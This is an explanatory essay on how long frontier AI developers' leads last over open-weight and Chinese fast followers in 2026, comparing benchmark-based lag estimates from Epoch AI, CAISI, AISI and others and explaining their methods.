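# How Long Can a Lead at the AI Frontier Last? Fast Followers, Distillation and Secrecy

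## What does it mean to lead at the AI frontier, and who follows?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use. Fast followers, a wider group of mostly Chinese developers, reach similar results some months later, usually with less money and fewer chips. This delay matters to the investors who pay for a lead and to governments. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

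### How developers build, sell and test a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to compute how a text should continue. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost everything the model can do depends on the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware has the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means the program uses only a fraction of the weights at each step. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, so it needs much less computation than if it used them all.

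Training sets a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more probable. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it useful, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems such as repairing a faulty program, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

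A developer can repeat post-training without repeating pre-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes the difference between them mainly to much more reinforcement learning. So a follower with a decent base model can improve on it again in about three months without paying for a new one. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, changed both pre-training and post-training for V4.1-Flash and reports that the model beats the company's previous flagship, V4-Pro.

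Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For pre-training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens)

Pre-training a model with ten times the active parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times as much compute. A company also needs compute for reinforcement learning and for serving its customers.

Those customers usually reach a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back. A model offered only in this way is called closed. Its weights stay on the servers, and the developer can charge by the token, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2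 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the training data and code, and notes that the licences can impose conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3, for example, need a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million. No licence can bring the weights back once they are published. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model on private machines where nobody monitors it.

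Giving away an expensive model can make business sense for a company short of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, argues that publishing the weights spreads the model further than Moonshot could, because other organisations can host it on their own hardware. A developer can also release a model's weights and still sell access to it. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Amazon sells access to its new Ergo model through its cloud service and lets customers download the weights.

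AI models are usually compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can no longer show which model leads once the top models all get nearly the same high score. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, separated strong models from weak ones in 2022. Within 16 months models had in effect solved it, and by late 2024 DeepSeek's open model matched the roughly 96% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (RedMonk, 2026). Benchmarks can also leak into training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. Analysts who want to compare models across several years therefore combine many tests into a single index. The Progress Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, recur in the debate about leads.

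### Who leads and who follows in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had the highest Progress Index score of any publicly available model on 3 December, at 368 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called its "new frontier model" (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that day that it scores a little below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Google's entry is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced as the company's strongest model. Google has plenty of money and chips, but it too had been catching up. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, described a long gap at the top of Google's range before the Gemini 4 series appeared in September.

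Moonshot leads the followers, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 337 on the same index, the best of any open-weight model and roughly where Anthropic had been three months earlier. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September and is sending its V4-Pro customers to it until a V4.1-Pro is ready. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that Alibaba, the e-commerce group, previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in July and promised to publish the weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August, and MiniMax has M3.

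The American open-weight developers are a more mixed group. Amazon (2026) released the newest of their models, Ergo, on 1 December. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, the highest of the American open-weight models. Meta has Muse Spark Open, the chipmaker Nvidia has Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the start-up Thinking Machines has the Inkling series. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of their gpt-oss and Gemma models, but keep their best models closed.

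The apparent gap between leaders and followers depends heavily on the test. Amazon published scores for Ergo alongside those of rival models, including GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model solved on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Amazon Ergo (open-weight) |
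|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, unpublished tasks) | 78.7 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, unpublished tasks) | 72.6 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 |

A Chinese open-weight model leads the world on DeepSWE but gets only about half of Fable's score on the science tasks. GPT-5.5, also in Amazon's comparison, helps explain the contrast. It scored 69.2 on DeepSWE, only two points below its successor, but 6.3 on the science benchmark, where its successor reached 67.9. DeepSWE scores barely differ between these two generations of OpenAI's models, so a follower's good score there is weak evidence that it has caught up. Amazon's private tasks have the advantage that nobody can have trained on them, but they come from Amazon's own businesses, which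 may partly explain Ergo's win over Kimi on them.

### Three leads that people confuse

"The gap" in news reports may mean any of three things. One is the lead of one company over another, such as Anthropic over Google or Moonshot over DeepSeek, which can open and close within a single country. Another is the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which is how long it takes before anyone can download what only a few companies could previously offer. The third is the lead of the United States over China, which compares the best model from each country, whether its weights are open or closed.

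The lead of closed models over open-weight models is often about the same size as the lead of the United States over China, because the best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. China's strength in open-weight models is fairly recent. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases lists eight for 2023 and 2024, of which two are Chinese and the rest come from Meta and the French company Mistral. For 2025 and 2026, up to August, it lists ten, of which nine are Chinese. Users have also moved toward Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

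Because the two groups are nearly the same, writers conflate the two comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* compares Chinese open-weight models with American frontier models. Epoch AI also found an average gap of four months for 2026, but between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country.

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones differs from the American lead over China in several ways. Ergo, an American open-weight model, trails Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, so China leads among open-weight models. A Chinese model can also be closed, if only temporarily. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and published the weights on 4 November, and Maier remarked that nobody outside the company could check its figures before then. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing weights and sold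 their later models only through an API, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model until a developer elsewhere published a better one. The lead of closed over open-weight models would grow in the meantime, but the American lead over China need not change, because the Chinese companies could keep improving their closed models.

### Public and internal leads

All of these comparisons use released models, so they measure a public lead, the advantage of one developer's best released model over a rival's. An internal lead is the advantage of the best model a developer has, released or not, over the best that its rivals have. Raschka cautions about his own figures that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

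Some of the delay is visible from outside. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and opened it to developers and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The earlier Gemini 4 Argon went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 for software migrations, which the company calls otherwise infeasible, before customers had it. Even after release, a company can offer two tiers of access. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it. Dates like these give only a minimum for the delay, because they show when a company was ready to announce a model, which may be long after it first had one.

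A public lead can also shrink without any change in what anybody knows how to build. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, an episode that The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) mentioned alongside Moonshot's launch a month later. The withdrawal immediately cut Anthropic's public lead but did not change its weights or know-how. A developer's internal lead isn't always larger than its public one, since followers can hold models back too.

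### What the dispute is about

One camp holds that any lead based on models alone disappears within months. It points to earlier leads that followers closed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 and with GPT-4o that December, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite measure to GPT-4o's 95.5. In July 2026 Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". The other camp holds that followers stay behind and depend on the leader for the next thing to imitate. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looked at WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that 11 months after OpenAI's first reasoning model no open model had matched it there. *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the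 Rankings* reports that Lambert, who follows open models closely, now thinks they are unlikely to equal the closed laboratories in every dimension. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast a frontier open model for 3 December 2026, but when that day came Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Much of this evidence fits both views. DeepSeek V3 did match GPT-4o, but OpenAI had by then moved on to reasoning models. The main disagreement is over whether followers could keep up their pace if the leader gave them less to work with, and over how much a lead of a few months is worth.

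How long a lead lasts depends on how followers catch up, which they do in three main ways. They can train their own models on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. They can reuse published methods, including those from other followers. Moonshot, for example, released a technical report and key training infrastructure with Kimi K3's weights. Followers can also benefit from falling costs, since models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

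## How far behind are the followers?

Most overall estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is near the bottom of that range, and the eight months that a US government testing centre measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the top. On private tests, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen, the lag reaches ten months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

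### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Analysts can calculate it from published scores and release dates. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it is a forecast.

The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. If both make steady progress on some index, then:

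backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ points the leader gains per year

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ points the follower gains per year

If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, it was at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will have improved further.

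*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated both lags in July. The backward-looking estimate put the best Chinese model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forward-looking estimate had the Chinese trend line reaching the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai gave about nine months. These forecasts are uncertain. The 90% range around the eleven-month figure runs from under nine months to over fourteen, and Mythos Preview's score is itself an estimate, because Epoch AI had not published one.

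People who defend computer systems need to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. Nearly all the published figures are backward-looking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a lag of four to seven months, but the institute cautions that this result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

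### Starting and stopping a clock

The simplest way to measure a backward-looking lag is to time how long each score stays out of the followers' reach:

1. Pick a benchmark and mark thresholds on it, say every five percentage points.
2. Start a clock for each threshold on the day a closed model first reaches it.
3. Stop the clock on the day an open-weight model first reaches it.
4. Repeat for other benchmarks and average the times.

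OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka measures the lag similarly on the Progress Index, by finding the first closed model to reach each open-weight model's score, and he also gets 130 days for R1.

No open-weight model has reached the leader's latest scores, so some lags are still growing, and it matters how the analyst dates each one. If lags are dated by the month in which the leader reached the score, the most recent months contain only the lags that ended quickly, and followers seem to be speeding up even if they aren't. Dating lags by the month in which a follower caught up avoids this bias, but it can make a follower look further behind than it is. A follower that passes several score thresholds at once ends several lags, and the lowest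 threshold gives the longest lag because the leader passed it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, ended a lag of about ten months, although the model as a whole was less far behind than that.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December, no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A follower's lag drops at each big release and climbs until the next one, so estimates made on release day measure it at its low points.

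Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and measured the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times, recalculated every score, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous, because a model that is probably worse can count as a match. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

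Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which avoids having to define a match. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI illustrates an 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. The headline figure of four months is therefore best read as a lower estimate, and six or seven months summarizes the same data better.

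### Putting models on one scale

Both the ECI and the US government's estimates depend on a way of combining many tests into one score. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Exam results show which students are strong and also which questions are hard, and a statistician can estimate both at once. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula is:

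p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it looks for the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

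The formula implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given gap in capability θ therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy tasks as on hard ones.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap is 2.3 triplings, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly twelve times DeepSeek's. The tripling is rounded; CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, which would make the gap about fourteenfold.

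Twelvefold odds can be a large difference or almost none, depending on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

The two models perform similarly on easy tasks but differ on hard ones. This is why both could score 96% on one of CAISI's easier mathematics tests.

CAISI converts points into months by finding the earlier American model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the two lines are also roughly eight months apart.

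Epoch AI builds the ECI in a similar way, but from whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how fast scores rise as models improve. A benchmark that barely distinguishes good models from bad ones has a shallow slope and counts for less. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and existing scores can shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds new data.

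### The estimates side by side

Besides the four-month figure, Epoch AI has published an earlier estimate for open-weight models, one for Chinese models, and one for cyber skills alone. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 used the threshold method to measure about 110 lags.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and best models since 2023, on the ECI | 3 months |
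| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023, on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by thresholds | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in 2026, on the ECI | 4 months |
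| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, on the Progress Index | 93 days |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by three months and Chinese models by seven, the largest disagreement within one organisation, even though both estimates use the ECI and cover nearly the same years. Part of the difference comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which for a while in 2024 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shortened the average lag for open-weight models but did not affect the average for Chinese ones. Epoch AI also used different matching rules, treating two models as equal in the Chinese comparison only if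 they were within one point of each other, but in the open-weight comparison if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI also averaged the two lags in different ways. In October 2025 it measured how long the followers took to reach each score, and gave every score level equal weight. For China it averaged the lag over days, so long waits between Chinese releases raised the figure. The Chinese lag ranged from four to fourteen months, and was longest when Chinese models were trying to pass GPT-4. The three-month figure is also imprecise. It was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

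Lags differ by skill as well. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI ran fewer of these long exercises and treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

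Epoch AI bases its cyber estimate on a separate index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The open-weight leader in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, checking photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

A follower can also be close to the leaders on average but fail at the hardest part of a task. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious stage of an attack, in 41 attempts, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

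### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's suite it was eight months behind. CAISI's scores, which give the percentage of tasks each model solved, show where the extra six months come from.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
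|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software engineering) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly exposed | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
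| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to match Opus 4.6, scoring higher on four of them. On the first three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, it trails by 14 to 17 points.

DeepSeek may have trained its model towards well-known tests, or chosen to report the ones it did well on, whereas CAISI committed to its suite before it saw any results. Another possible explanation for the table is that several of the public tests are nearly useless for telling strong models apart. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, is more than 500 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, yet it scored 74% on FrontierScience to GPT-5.5's 79%. A follower would look close to the leader on a test like that even if it had never trained for it.

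In the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter questioned CAISI's test suite. The commenter thought DeepSeek was probably well tuned for public tests, but offered a less charitable reading in which the US government had found that American models win on tests only it can run. The commenter added that an evaluator who overlooks bugs affecting some models more than others can skew the result, and that a Chinese-led comparison might well find the opposite.

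This objection is strongest against PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so nobody else can check the result. It is weaker against the other two tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only part of it. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. As for bugs, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That rules out a badly broken set-up but doesn't prove that the model performed at its best as an agent, working through a long task with software tools. CAISI used the same generic agent program and token limits for every model, and a developer might get more out of its own model with a program built for it.

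CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas. If only these nine benchmarks count, the single tests in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each carry a fifth of the total, and PortBench carries a tenth. DeepSeek did worst on these three tests, which together make up half the weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. Equal weighting by subject is reasonable, and CAISI chose it without regard to the outcome, but a suite with two more science tests and no abstract reasoning would have produced a shorter lag.

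Something like that may have happened in July. CAISI's suite for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, and the measured lag was six months instead of eight. GLM-5.2 was also a newer model from a different company, so the change of tests may explain some of the difference or none of it. The developer's claims again exceeded CAISI's results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The model's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied and CAISI agreed to use.

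### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks is better evidence that public tests understate how far behind the followers are, because it covers many models and doesn't depend on one government's suite. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysis also measures the gap by when models reached each score rather than by comparing their current scores, which reduces the problem of scores crowding together at the top.

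Developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by letting the questions leak into the training data, training the model on similar problems, or keeping whichever version scores best. Leaders can do all of this too, but Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively, so it warns that its figures may understate the gap.

Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the lag because of hosting faults. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often run its model through another hosting company that promises to keep no data. Hosting a large model is difficult, and a subtle mistake can make it perform worse without anyone noticing. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. CAISI hosts the models itself and still found a lag of eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

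Some tests that count as private have also leaked to the leading developers. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have had to send the ARC-AGI questions through closed developers' APIs. If that helped the closed models, they reached their scores earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the lag look longer than it is. Private tests also tend to cover different skills from public ones. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning were private, so a real weakness in the followers' reasoning would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the tests being private.

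Some benchmarks also lacked results for important models, so a Claude model judged which thresholds to accept, and the human analysts overruled it in some cases. Leaders often have more models tested than followers do, which gives them more chances at a lucky early score. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had all their models run by a single independent tester under comparable conditions. The difference between public and private tests is probably too large for these flaws to explain, but they are a good reason to treat eight to ten months as a rough estimate.

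The lag could be even longer for ordinary work. Closed developers have more business customers, so they see more of the tasks people bring to a model. Even private benchmarks usually consist of problems whose answers software can check, and these are also the easiest problems to train on. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested it well yet.

### Different indexes and different release dates

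Composite indexes can give different lags for the same model. scaling01 put the best Chinese model of July 2026 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which followers do well on, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and its weights do not depend on how hard each test is. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

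Raschka used the same firm's Progress Index instead of its Intelligence Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. The choice affects how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with the leading models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. That ranking might suggest that Moonshot had overtaken one of the leaders, while Raschka's figures put it two to three months behind another.

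The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Raschka dates Kimi K3.1 Pro's release to the day Moonshot published its weights, which is right for anyone who wants to download the model. Using 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled it, would cut the lag at release from 64 days to 52.

None of these estimates includes the time that leaders keep a model to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it.

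## Are leads getting shorter?

Followers took more than a year to match the leading models of early 2023, and have usually taken two to nine months to match later ones. Most of that drop came by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Since then the lag has risen and fallen with each big release. SemiAnalysis claims the lag halves with every generation of models, but that result depends heavily on which models count as a match.

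### What a half-life would mean

The half-life of a lead is the median time between a leader first reaching a capability level and a follower matching it. Raschka's release lags give a small example. Llama 3.1 405B arrived 71 days after the first closed model with its score, DeepSeek-R1 130 days after, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. Sorted by length, these are 64, 71, 95 and 130. The median lies halfway between the middle two:

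(71 + 95) ÷ 2 = 83 days

Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days, doesn't belong in this sample because it did not end anyone's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Ergo's score four weeks earlier.

Four lags are too few to show a trend. A straight line fitted to all four falls by about 8 days a year, but one fitted without Llama 3.1 405B falls by about 32 days a year.

A leader can also keep its place when the half-life is short. Suppose a leader reaches a new level every month and a follower matches each one exactly three months later. The half-life is three months, yet the follower is always three levels behind. If the leader speeds up to two levels a month and the lag stays at three months, the follower will be six levels behind. A similar speedup has happened on the ECI, where Epoch AI puts the pace at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 since reasoning models appeared. A six-month lag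 equals 3 points at the old pace and 7 at the new one.

An old radioactive atom is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one, so the share that remains after t days is 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. If leads behaved this way with a half-life of 83 days, followers would match a quarter of new levels within 34 days, and a quarter would still be unmatched after 166. But all four lags are between 64 and 130 days. That looks more like a delay than exponential decay, which makes sense if a follower needs some minimum time to train and test a model. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they give no reason to expect leads to follow a half-life.

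The 83-day median is probably too short, because it leaves out levels that followers were slow to match. Claude Fable 5 set a new high on the Progress Index on 9 June 2026. Kimi K3 fell short of it in July, so an analyst working in August could not have recorded a lag for Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, though an open-weight model missing from Raschka's chart may have passed it earlier. The 148 days do not appear in his figures, because he measures each follower's lag only from the newest level it reached. Adding them raises the median to 95 days.

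Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the sample and record that each survived for at least a certain time. We can treat leads the same way. Suppose we added two levels that had gone unmatched for 150 days to the original four lags. The median of the six would be about 112 days, midway between 95 and 130, however long the last two took to be matched. A very recent level changes little. Fable 5.2's score of 368, for example, had gone unmatched for only 24 days on 3 December.

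### GPT-4, o1 and Opus 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The best open-weight model that summer, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's composite. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than GPT-4, scored 75.7. Followers closed most of the gap in 2024, partly because OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so they were not much more capable.

Even this match is hard to date. Raschka's figure of 71 days runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B. On SemiAnalysis's tests, however, that Llama model scored 9.5 points below GPT-4o, and the match came only with DeepSeek V3 in December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

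OpenAI opened a new gap in September 2024 with o1-preview. Reasoning models like it work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later, but analysts still disagree about whether it caught up:

| Measure | OpenAI model | Open-weight match | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| SemiAnalysis composite | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
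| ECI, higher score required | o1 (full version, December 2024) | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 7 months |
| WeirdML | o1 | None by August 2025 | Over 11 months |

The ECI row uses scores from Epoch AI. The updated R1 came within a point of the full o1 in May 2025, so a rule that counted this as a match would shorten that lag to a little over five months. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML but had not passed it. Followers evidently learned to build a reasoning model within about four months, but took longer to match OpenAI's across many kinds of problem.

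SemiAnalysis dates the next jump, in agents, to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, because Opus was much more reliable than earlier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests 4.8 months later, in April 2026. The gap was nearly the same on the ECI, where Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Opus 4.5 on 7 April.

### Kimi K3 and the lead that was said to be gone

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". According to Shen, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fedasiuk put the remaining gap at a matter of weeks.

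They had some good evidence. On Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and Axios put its cost at 40% less. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

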